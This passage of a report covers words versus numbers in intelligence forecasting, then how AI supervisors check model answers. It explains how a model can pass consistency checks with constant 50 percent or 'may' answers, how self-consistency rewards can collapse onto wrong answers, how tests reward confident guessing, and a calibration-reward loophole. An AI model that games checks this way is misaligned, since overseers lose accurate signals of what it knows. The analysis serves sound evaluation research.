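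Suppose three forecasters say 60, 70 and 80 percent, and the one who says 80 has the best record and gets half the weight. The weighted average is about 73 percent, and extremizing with an *a* of 2.1 raises it to about 89 percent. Extremizing improves the Brier score from 0.07 to 0.01 if the event happens, but worsens it from 0.54 to 0.80 if it does not.

Extremizing makes sense when forecasters know different things. If four people start from even odds and each learns a separate fact that justifies 70 percent, the average of their forecasts is 70 percent. A person who knew all four facts would multiply the odds by 7/3 four times and arrive at about 97 percent. But if all four had read the same newspaper article, 70 percent would be right and extremizing would make the forecast overconfident. The researchers therefore estimated the exponent from past results instead of assuming one.

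In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues report that this algorithm beat the simple average of a control group by "as much as 60%". That was the largest gain, and some of it may have come from better forecasters rather than the algorithm. The project won every year, but IARPA stopped funding the other universities' groups after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. In the last two years, the project therefore competed against control groups, analysts and benchmarks.

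### What is lost by rounding to words

Researchers used the tournament's numerical forecasts to measure how much information a forecaster loses by using a vaguer scale. In *The Value of Precision*, Friedman and colleagues analysed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. Each person had made at least 25 forecasts in a year.

They coarsened the forecasts by replacing each exact probability with the midpoint of a wider band. They tried the seven official bands of Directive 203, seven equal bands, and three bands to represent low, moderate and high confidence. They also tried two bands to represent estimative verbs, assuming that "we judge" means only that something is more likely than not. They then calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. If the average score on a question rose from 0.16 to 0.20, for example, the loss was 25 percent.

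With only two bands, a forecast of 97 percent becomes 75 percent, the midpoint between 50 and 100. If the event happens, the score rises from 0.0009 to 0.0625, which is about 69 times as high. The last column shows the expected average score if such events happen 97 percent of the time.

| Scale | 97% becomes | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
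| Exact number | 97% | 0.001 | 0.941 | 0.029 |
| Official seven bands | 97% | 0.001 | 0.941 | 0.029 |
| Seven equal bands | 93% | 0.005 | 0.862 | 0.031 |
| Three confidence levels | 83% | 0.028 | 0.694 | 0.048 |
| Estimative verbs (two bands) | 75% | 0.063 | 0.563 | 0.078 |

Across the whole tournament, coarsening increased the Brier scores by the following percentages.

| Scale | All forecasters, mean | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean | Superforecasters, median |
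|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official seven bands | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Estimative verbs (two bands) | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

Most forecasters lose very little accuracy when their estimates are rounded to words with fixed limits. The average score before rounding was 0.153, and a loss of 0.7 percent adds only about 0.001. Friedman and colleagues rightly stress that the loss is consistent, but it is too small to give an agency much reason to abandon the official bands if readers understand them.

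Rounding hurt superforecasters more because their finer distinctions were accurate. Their percentage losses were also large partly because their scores were so low to begin with. If rounding raises a score from 0.01 to 0.06, that counts as a 500 percent loss, although 0.06 is still very good. The mean loss is far above the median because a few questions had especially large losses.

The width of the bands at the ends matters most. With seven equal bands, the top one runs from 86 to 100 percent, so a superforecaster's 99 percent is rounded to 93. The official scale has a separate band for 95 to 99 percent, which helps explain why superforecasters lost 6.1 percent with it, compared with 40.4 percent with seven equal bands. This supports Wintle and colleagues' suggestion to reserve some words for extreme probabilities.

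Words with no numerical limits reduce accuracy much more. The researchers did not simulate "possible", but a reader who learns nothing about the odds from it might as well assume 50 percent. That would give a score of 0.25 on every question, 63 percent worse than the average forecaster's actual score.

Everyone in the tournament forecast in numbers, so the study simulated the effect of using words rather than testing it. The researchers reply that an analyst who picks an official phrase must already have decided roughly where the probability lies, and that there is no reliable way to score a phrase such as "high confidence" against a number. Their method assumes that readers take each phrase to mean the midpoint of its official band. Readers in Wintle and colleagues' study often did not, so the real loss of accuracy could be larger. It could be smaller if people judge more carefully in words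 than in numbers.

### Is a precise number falsely precise?

The tournament shows that an analyst's "70 percent" can contain more information than "probably", which critics of numbers doubt, but that this depends on the forecaster. The average superforecaster could reliably use 11.3 categories of probability, meaning that rounding to fewer made the forecasts measurably worse. The researchers calculated that an otherwise average person who had no training and worked alone could use only about three. That may be an underestimate, because losses in accuracy are harder to detect for people who have made few forecasts.

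Training, teamwork and practice were associated with more useful precision, but education and skill with numbers were not. This weakens the idea that Kent's "poets" are naturally unsuited to giving percentages, although the poets most reluctant to use numbers probably didn't volunteer for a numerical forecasting contest.

Brier scores also measure the difference between a 6-in-10 and a 7-in-10 chance, the subject of the intelligence textbook's question. If the real chance is 70 percent and an analyst writes 60, the expected score worsens from 0.21 to 0.22. One such error rarely changes a decision, but many could, and an agency does not know in advance which will matter.

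Some of the results support the critics, because many people who forecast 99 or 100 percent would have scored better with vaguer estimates. When the researchers rounded the most extreme forecasts to the midpoints of seven equal bands, the median score for all forecasters improved by 0.5 percent under one scoring rule and by 7.5 percent under another that penalizes confident mistakes more severely.

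Another worry is that officials will trust a number too much. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested this with 407 national security officials, most of them US military officers, and 3,017 members of the public. Participants read about proposed actions such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. Some saw probabilities in official words, such as "likely", and others saw the matching percentages, such as 65 percent. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 their support for acting and their support for waiting to gather more information.

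In a group of 199 officials who read about the hostage rescue, average support for acting was lower with numbers (4.5) than with words (5.3), and support for waiting was higher (4.1 compared with 3.1). Numbers also made the public more cautious. If numbers created an illusion of rigor, they should have had the opposite effect and made people readier to act. But among the other 208 officials, who read about three kinds of action, the overall effect on support for acting was close to zero and not significant.

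The numbers may have prompted caution because they were lower than the probabilities officials read into the words, not because they seemed rigorous. An official who takes "likely" to mean 75 percent, as Wark's analysts took "probably", will find "65 percent" less encouraging. Even so, the experiment doesn't support the fear that numbers make officials reckless.

The evidence is less favorable to numbers when people have to produce them. In another experiment, 208 of the officials and 1,561 members of the public answered questions such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either percentages or seven official phrases, which tested words against numbers directly, unlike the coarsening study. They then converted both groups' answers to the same rough scale, so the percentages had no advantage from their extra detail.

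People who used percentages were more overconfident, especially those whose judgment was poor. A person who is nearly sure may write 95 percent, whereas the phrase "very likely" covers probabilities as low as 80 percent. The researchers had also considered that people might instead hedge their numbers to avoid criticism, but these participants had no critics to fear. The Canadian analysts, who had to defend their numbers to managers and officials, were too cautious.

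Overconfidence may be fairly easy to reduce. Friedman's *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that, in a study with 1,894 participants, two minutes of training significantly improved national security officials' judgments. This suggests that an agency should train analysts before asking them for numbers, which DIA did not do consistently in the 1970s.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30 percent?

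The project's most famous result is that amateurs beat professionals who had access to secrets. Campbell (2015), in *What I've Learned from the Good Judgment Project*, quotes a 2014 radio story that called the project's predictions "often better even than intelligence analysts with access to classified information" and attributed this only to "one report". In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues write that intelligent lay people using the project's methods could be 30 percent more accurate than professional analysts.

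Their source for this is a study by Goldstein and colleagues of the intelligence agencies' prediction market, so the professionals in the comparison were traders in that market and not necessarily the experts on each question. Nobody compared the project's forecasts with finished intelligence reports. Mandel's objection that traders chose their own questions applies here too.

The claim also compares the two groups' combined forecasts, not a typical superforecaster with a typical analyst. The project's methods included training, teams and an algorithm for combining forecasts, whereas a market combines them through prices. Some of the 30 percent could therefore come from a better way of combining forecasts by people of similar ability. To test this, researchers would have to apply the same algorithm to both groups' individual forecasts on the same questions.

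Stastny and Lehner found the market more accurate than intelligence reports, but this doesn't show that superforecasters beat the reports by even more. Stastny and Lehner's readers had to guess what probabilities the reports implied, and the questions were different. The Canadian analysts' average score of 0.074 was better than the superforecasters' 0.093, but the analysts' questions may have been easier, so the scores don't show which group forecast better.

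Superforecasters do not always beat specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined forecasts made in 2022 by superforecasters and by experts in subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups performed about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. These experts were not intelligence analysts, so the result does not refute the 30 percent figure, but it is a reason not to generalize from that figure to amateurs and professionals in other fields.

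### Questions that are easy to score and questions that matter

IARPA could only ask questions that would resolve during the tournament. On average, people made the forecasts in the coarsening study 76 days before the question closed. Rounding had similar effects on shorter and longer forecasts, but this result may not hold for forecasts five or ten years ahead, which the study didn't test. In Tetlock's earlier research, accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

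The participants were also unusual. They had volunteered, 83 percent were men, and 57 percent had postgraduate training. They could choose which questions to answer, although Mellers and colleagues adjusted for this when they compared groups. The tournament shows what interested people can do with clear questions and regular feedback, but not how willing analysts with careers to protect would be to make such forecasts.

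The requirement for a clear outcome excluded some of the most important questions. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". He did not give a probability, and the best plan available might have had a 10 percent chance or a 90 percent one. Even if he had given a number, people could have disagreed about what counted as success. Friedman (2025) notes that in many national security decisions the boundary between success and failure is subjective.

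A tournament organiser could ask whether the Afghan government will control a certain number of districts by a certain date. This question is easy to score, but a government can hold more districts and still be losing the war. If an agency rewards analysts only for their scores, the analysts have a reason to concentrate on such questions and neglect the judgment the president needs. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed made a similar complaint about forecasting platforms.

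One remedy, which Arc Digital attributes to Tetlock, is to break a large question into a cluster of smaller ones. For Afghanistan, forecasters could also predict how many soldiers will desert, whether an election will take place on schedule, and whether a neighbouring country will cut off supply routes. If several of these go badly, confidence in the plan should fall. Someone still has to judge how much each answer matters to the larger question, and no scoring rule can determine that. But the smaller questions make the parts of the argument testable, so two analysts who disagree about the war can find out which of them understands the army or the election better.

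### What governments adopted

US agencies learned how to improve forecasts but did not make tournaments part of their routine. The government let the classified prediction market close in 2020, and US intelligence agencies were running no forecasting tournaments when Arc Digital published its article. According to the article, Tetlock suggests that they had none because tournaments exposed how inaccurate experienced professionals were. That would fit the argument about fear of blame, but Tetlock was the tournament's most prominent advocate, and officials in Samotin and colleagues' study gave several other reasons for neglecting the market.

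DIA had turned against the percentages it printed in the 1970s. In January 2015, while the tournament was still running, the agency wrote in guidance that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages in its products", as quoted in Friedman and colleagues' study of officials. It also grouped "possible", "could" and "might" with "do not know" and "unable to assess". This was close to Kent's rule that analysts should use "possible" for events to which they could not assign odds.

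Britain went further with tournaments in April 2020, when the government launched Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting website for its own staff. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies predicting whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date or how far Covid rates would fall. Participants forecast anonymously, use only public information, and can comment on one another's reasoning. The site ranks them by accuracy.

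By the time of the Arc Digital article, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. That is about eight per person, compared with an average of about 485 in the coarsening study. About 200 people took part regularly, and 30 to 40 questions were open at any time. Many participants had probably made too few forecasts for anyone to tell skill from luck.

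Anonymity may encourage officials to give honest numbers, because a junior diplomat can contradict a senior one without risking their career. But the government has not released the results, so outsiders can't tell whether its forecasters are well calibrated or whether they improve ministers' decisions. Cosmic Bazaar's status in 2026 is also unclear, because the available descriptions date from its early years.

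*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes linking forecasting methods more closely to structured analytic techniques, the formal procedures analysts use to organise evidence and challenge assumptions. If analysts who used these techniques also gave scored forecasts, US agencies could get the evidence that Tetlock and Mellers found missing in 2011.

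## How checks on AI answers can reward noncommittal ones

IARPA could score its volunteers because every question resolved while the tournament was running. People who supervise AI models often have no outcome to check answers against, or would not recognise a right answer. A model may forecast events decades ahead, or choose chess moves that no human plays well enough to judge.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, suggested finding mistakes in such cases by asking the model several related questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the football World Cup but only a 40 percent chance of getting through the group stage. A supervisor who knows nothing about the teams can still tell that at least one figure is wrong, because a team has to get through the group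 stage to win the cup.

These consistency checks find real errors. Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, gave Black a 68 percent chance of winning in one position, then 0 percent after Black played the move Leela had recommended. Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models of the time, on forecasting questions. They measured each inconsistency on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2.

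| Check | Requirement | GPT-3.5 failures | GPT-4 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and will not happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewording a question does not change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts of a world record, for example, never get worse in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | The chance of A given B, times the chance of B, equals the chance of B given A, times the chance of A | 68.6% | 58.8% |

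A failed check proves that the model has made a mistake somewhere, but a model can pass and still give wrong answers. Fluri and colleagues make the same point about software, which can still have bugs when a search finds none.

### A model that always says 50 percent

A model can pass by giving the same noncommittal answer to every question. Suppose a model assigns a 50 percent chance to a government falling this year and a 50 percent chance to it not falling. The two figures add up to 100, so the model passes the negation check perfectly. A second model draws on information about the country and gives 80 percent and 25 percent, which add up to 105. The table shows the average Brier score for each model's two answers. The last column assumes that such governments fall 80 percent of the time.

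| Model's answers | Error on the negation check | Score if the government falls | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 points | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% and 25% | 5 points | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

A supervisor who uses only the negation check will prefer the first model, although it has no information about the government. The supervisor can see the second model's advantage only by comparing many answers with outcomes.

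A model can also give noncommittal answers in words. "The government may fall" and "the government may not fall" do not contradict each other, so they also pass a check for contradictions. Comparing these answers with the outcome helps less than it does with numerical probabilities, because "may" does not give a number to score.

Answering 0.5 to every question passes even the Bayes' rule check, since both sides of the equation equal 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. GPT-4 failed this check more often than any of the others, so a model that always answered 0.5 would have scored better on it than GPT-4.

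In *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) gave GPT-4 sets of 20 measurements, such as the heights of specimens. They asked it to choose a phrase, from "almost certainly" to "almost certainly not", for the chance that the next measurement would fall within a given range. One check compared its choices across questions with steadily rising confidence levels. GPT-4 got a high score on this check by choosing the same phrase each time, but its score dropped steeply on a stricter check that did not accept repeated answers.

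### Which checks catch the constant answer

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models with ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They point out that a forecaster who always says 50 percent passes three of the checks. Working through the other seven shows that this forecaster passes four more.

In the table, *P*, *Q* and *R* stand for events and also for the probabilities a model gives them. The last two columns show the correlation between inconsistency on each check and worse Brier scores, for questions from forecasting websites and for questions based on news articles. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

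| Check | Requirement | Constant 50% | Correlation, websites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | *P* + not-*P* = 1 | Passes | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | Same event, same probability | Passes | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | If *P* implies *Q*, *P* is no higher than *Q* | Passes | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| AndOr | *P* + *Q* = (*P* or *Q*) + (*P* and *Q*) | Passes | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| And | (*P* and *Q*) is no higher than *P* or *Q* alone, and no lower than *P* + *Q* − 1 | Passes | 0.72 | 0.71 |
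| Or | (*P* or *Q*) is at least as high as each alone, and no higher than their sum | Passes | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Expected evidence | *P* is the average of its values with and without *Q*, weighted by how likely *Q* is | Passes | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| But | (*P* or *Q*) = *P* + (*Q* without *P*) | Fails: 0.5 against 1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Conditional | *P* × (*Q* given *P*) = (*P* and *Q*) | Fails: 0.25 against 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
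| Double conditional | The same for three events | Fails: 0.125 against 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The three checks that catch the constant answer were also among the best predictors of accuracy. Of the seven checks that the constant answer passes, only "And" did as well on both sets of questions. The pattern is weaker on the paper's other measure of inconsistency, where the correlation for "But" on website questions falls to 0.20. Still, a supervisor who can run only a few checks would do better to ask about conditional probabilities than about negations.

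Using questions with three or more possible outcomes also makes it possible to detect a model that always answers 50 percent. If three parties could win an election and the model gives each a 50 percent chance, the total is 150 percent instead of 100.

A model can have a consistent picture of the world and still know nothing. Paleka and colleagues expected that a model would find it difficult to pass many different checks without such a picture. Suppose a model treats every basic question as a separate coin flip. It gives 50 percent to each event, 25 percent to two events both happening, 75 percent to at least one of them, and 12.5 percent to three all happening. These figures satisfy all ten requirements, but the model still scores 0.25 on the basic questions.

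More checks of the same kind will not solve this problem. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes a test that covers everything the laws of probability require of a set of answers. It builds on a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which implies that someone can guarantee a profit by combining bets against a model's probabilities if and only if those probabilities violate these laws. Such a combination of bets is called a Dutch book. Andrews stresses that a model can pass the test and still have arbitrary beliefs, so he recommends using it to measure models and to supplement other training signals, but not as a goal in itself.

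### Know-nothing answers on the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied this test to 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They divided a share's possible return on the next trading day into four ranges and asked for the probability of each range and every combination of ranges, 14 questions in all. In one case, a model gave 40 percent to one range and 38.33 percent to the next, but 81.67 percent to the two together instead of their sum, 78.33. A bettor who bought the separate bets and sold the combined one would profit from the gap whatever the share did.

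The measure of inconsistency was the profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. It ranged from 0.002 for the best model to 0.199 for the worst. The models' Brier scores were much closer together, from 0.197 to 0.216.

We can work out how two models with no knowledge of the subject would have done on the same 14 questions. One assigns 50 percent to everything. The other treats the four ranges as equally likely, so it assigns 25 percent to one range, 50 to two and 75 to three.

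| Forecaster | Guaranteed profit against it | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Most consistent of the 15 models | 0.002 | 0.197–0.216 (range for all 15) |
| Least consistent of the 15 models | 0.199 | 0.197–0.216 (range for all 15) |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Four equally likely ranges | 0 | 0.214 |

The test easily detects a model that always answers 50 percent. A bettor could stake one unit against each of the four ranges, lose 0.5 on the range that occurs and win 0.5 on each of the other three, for a guaranteed profit of 1 on 4 units staked. But the second know-nothing model would have been more consistent than all 15 real ones. It would also have been more accurate than the least accurate of them, partly because daily share prices are hard to predict.

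Andrews and Sarkar's example at the other extreme is a forecaster who is certain that all share prices will rise by exactly 150 percent. That forecast is also perfectly consistent. So if a model does its arithmetic correctly, a consistency check can't distinguish a well-founded forecast from empty caution or groundless certainty.

A supervisor who wants a demanding test should ask each question in a separate session. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to one model in a single query, its inconsistency almost disappeared. Simple checks may already be too easy for some models. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* that most of the models they tested did very well on two such checks.

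### When consistency stops predicting accuracy

In practice, more consistent models tend to be more accurate. Rankings of Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models by consistency and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. When Paleka and colleagues combined all ten checks, inconsistency correlated with Brier scores at 0.85 on website questions and 0.66 on news questions. Errors on a general knowledge test correlated with those scores at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the link does not seem to come only from better models being better at everything. But Paleka and colleagues tested a small selection of models and left out any whose Brier score was worse than 0.25.

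These correlations come from models that nobody had optimised to pass the checks. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers to make them more consistent. Its consistency improved on the checks used for the adjustment, but its accuracy and its results on other checks did not reliably improve. The researchers warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to score well on the checks without forecasting better. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it.

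Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Failures on the negation check fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but failures on the paraphrasing check rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent.

A more recent paper, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), shows how far consistency and accuracy can diverge. It tested several ways of reconciling the forecasts of a system based on GPT-5.1.

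| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations where probabilities should add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model without special training to reconcile them | 4.0% worse | −100% |
| Moving the forecasts onto the set of consistent ones | 2.8% better | −100% |
| Training a model on outcomes as well as consistency | 9.3% better | −86% |

The first two methods removed every violation, but one made the forecasts less accurate and the other made them more accurate. A supervisor who saw only the consistency scores could not have told which of the two had improved accuracy, and would have ranked both above the third method, which gave the most accurate forecasts.

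### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Developers already train some models by rewarding agreement among the models' own answers. In one method, a model answers the same problem many times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the majority. This method needs no answer key. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that, under this reward, a model ends up always giving the answer it was most likely to give at the start, right or wrong. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes the same collapse onto the initial majority. The collapse does not always happen, and according to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have yet to settle when training without an answer key works.

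Rewarding a model for giving its most common answer reinforces that answer, whether or not it is a hedge. Suppose a model answers a forecasting question ten times, and says "possible" five times, "likely" three times and "unlikely" twice. Training on the most common answer will teach it to say "possible". If it had said "likely" most often, the same training would have taught it to say "likely" consistently, even with weak evidence.

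Vague answers may still have an advantage because they are easier to agree on, as when Kent's colleagues agreed on "serious possibility". A model whose estimate varies between attempts will contradict itself if it gives figures, but not if it says "may" each time. Training might therefore teach a language model to say "may", but none of these experiments shows that happening.

The closest example comes from video segmentation, where a model marks which parts of an image belong to an object. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) warns that a model rewarded only for agreeing with itself can settle on answers that match but are wrong, such as marking nothing. A model can easily agree with itself by giving an empty answer every time, just as it could by always answering "may".

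Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue for consistency training in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, accept that a model could satisfy a consistency measure with unhelpful answers. They suggest combining the measure with rewards for being helpful and specific.

### Tests that reward confident guesses

Other common tests push models the opposite way, towards sounding more certain than they should. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that most popular tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it.

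Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess when unsure | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
| Admit not knowing | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 |

The guesser wins by 10 points although it gives 30 false answers. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the guesser. A grader who marks down phrases such as "I think" or "probably" has a similar effect, because a model can then score higher by leaving out its doubts.

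Some evidence suggests that models sound too sure. Tanneru and colleagues found that models asked to state their confidence nearly always gave a figure close to the maximum, whether or not they were right, as described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026). This fits the argument about tests but does not show that tests were the cause, since models also learn from human writing in which people sound sure of themselves.

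Both pressures can affect the same model. Grading against an answer key rewards it for committing to an answer, while checking only for consistency rewards it for avoiding claims that could conflict with its other answers. The evidence for overconfidence comes mostly from questions with known answers, so it doesn't show how a model would behave after training on questions that supervisors can check only for consistency. Noncommittal answers are hardest to detect on those questions.

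### How models read "possible" and "unlikely"

Supervisors also use models to grade other models' answers, so the numbers models attach to probability words matter. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 expressions stood for. They compared the models' answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

The models ranked the words in the same order as people do. They agreed closely with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most of the other expressions higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which models put at about 51 percent on average and people at about 37. But people tend to split between those who take "possible" to mean almost no chance and those who take it to mean about 50 percent, and the models varied more on this word than on any other. The intelligence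 analysts in Wark's survey also gave 50 percent most often for "possibly" and "may".

This causes a problem when a supervisor has a model translate verbal answers into numbers and then applies the negation check. The table shows the totals that the averages imply for several pairs of answers, one to a claim and one to its opposite. The closer the total is to 100, the better the pair does.

| Answers to the claim and its opposite | Total, as models read the words | Total, as people read them |
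|---|---|---|
| "Probable" and "improbable" | 91 | 84 |
| "Likely" and "unlikely" | 96 | 85 |
| "Very likely" and "very unlikely" | 96 | 93 |
| "Possible" and "possible" | about 102 | about 74 |

The noncommittal pair comes closest to 100 when models are the readers, so it gets the best mark, but it gets the worst when people are the readers. Petridis and colleagues did not run this check, and individual models differ from the average, so a particular grader could rank the pairs differently. The researchers also tested the words alone, with only ten answers per word from each model under each set of instructions. Still, the figures suggest that using a model to translate the words into numbers may make noncommittal answers look better to a supervisor.

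In another part of the study, a model turned a number into a phrase, then turned the phrase back into a number in a separate query. GPT-5.5's second number was within 4.5 points of the original on average. Petridis and colleagues compared the models with one that always answered "equally likely", which would be 25 points out on average. This is a stricter standard than random guessing, because two random numbers between 0 and 100 differ by about 33 points on average. Four of the smaller models failed to beat the 25-point standard.

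Asking for an explanation usually made a model's answers steadier. But with GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, explaining sometimes led to an answer at the wrong end of the scale. In one attempt, it assigned "impossible" a probability of 90 percent.

A model's own opinions can also affect how it reads others' words. Petridis and colleagues cite a study in which Belem and colleagues found that models read the same expression as a higher probability when it described a statement they believed than when it described one they did not. People do this too, but much less. Mandel had suspected readers of US intelligence reports of the same bias. It would be a serious fault in a grader, which is supposed to judge what an answer says.

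Earlier models interpreted some common words less reliably. In the 2024 study by Tang and colleagues, GPT-4's answers differed significantly from those of 123 people on 12 of 17 expressions, and GPT-3.5's on 11. For "likely", GPT-4's median was 15 percentage points from the human median. The two studies used different words and instructions, so comparing them does not show how much models have improved.

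The differences affect users as well as graders. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than people do, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will think they are rarer than the model estimated. The word can mislead the patient even if the model's probability estimates are well calibrated.

### What developers tell their models

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, and confident and wrong. Unlike a test that gives no points for "I don't know", this ranking places a wrong guess below no answer.

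The ranking works only if someone can tell whether the answer was right. "It will probably rain tomorrow" is a hedged answer, and the next day's weather is evidence for or against it. "It may rain tomorrow" is compatible with either outcome, so it has no clear place among the five. A grader who counts it as a hedged right answer would put it second, above an honest "I don't know", although the user learns no more from it.

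Anthropic published its constitution in January 2026 to describe the character it wants its Claude models to have. The constitution says Claude should generally avoid being deliberately vague, and adds that openly declining to answer need not be vague. This separates "I won't answer that" from a reply that only looks like an answer. Kent's rule for "possible" was meant to make a similar distinction.

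The word "deliberately" makes the rule fairer but harder to enforce. A model that writes "it may" could be reporting real ignorance, repeating a common phrase from its training text, or giving the kind of answer that training rewarded. A supervisor who reads only the answer can't tell which.

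## Forecasting remedies applied to AI supervision

A supervisor who can't tell from an answer why a model wrote "it may" can change what the model has to provide. Researchers have found several ways to make human forecasters commit to definite claims, and most have a counterpart for AI. A supervisor can ask for a probability and score it, ask questions whose answers will become known, score what a reader understands the text to mean, compare forecasters with one another, or ask them what they meant.

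### Rewarding a stated probability

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program gives each answer a reward and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it encourages guessing, as do the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added the Brier score to this reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* that it is right. If *o* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

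*o* − (*q* − *o*)²

For an answer with a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because that maximizes *p*². The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right.

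| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The reward for correctness has to stay in the formula. If training rewarded only calibration, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers certain to be wrong with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods left this loophole open. It also returns if the Brier score is replaced by the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no limit. With natural logarithms, a model with an even chance of being right would average 0.50 − 0.69 = −0.19, which is worse than the 0 it would get for an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence.

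The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training. The calibration gap is the average difference between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

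| Model | Right answers, same kind of question | Calibration gap | Right answers, six other tests | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

The new reward improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy, while ordinary training made calibration worse on the other tests. Instructions alone improved calibration much less. When the researchers told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration gap fell only from 37 points to 34. The model trained with the new reward had a gap of 9 points even when they told it to skip the analysis.

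The 3-point gap doesn't show whether the model was more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model that was right 62.1 percent of the time and always stated 62.1 percent confidence would have no gap, and a Brier score of about 0.24. The trained model did better, scoring 0.21. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, it gave the right one more confidence about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So its confidence helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, but not a great deal. It also still gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. A newer method, *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on this reward by also using the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

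A model can still be vague about the event when its probabilities are scored. An answer with a 95 percent chance of being marked right earns about 0.90 on average, and one with a 60 percent chance earns 0.36. If a grader accepted "the country will face some instability" as a right answer, training would favour it over a forecast of a state of emergency. Damani and colleagues avoided this on the two-paragraph questions by requiring an exact match with an answer key. Forecasts need resolution criteria for the same reason.

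### Questions that will resolve later

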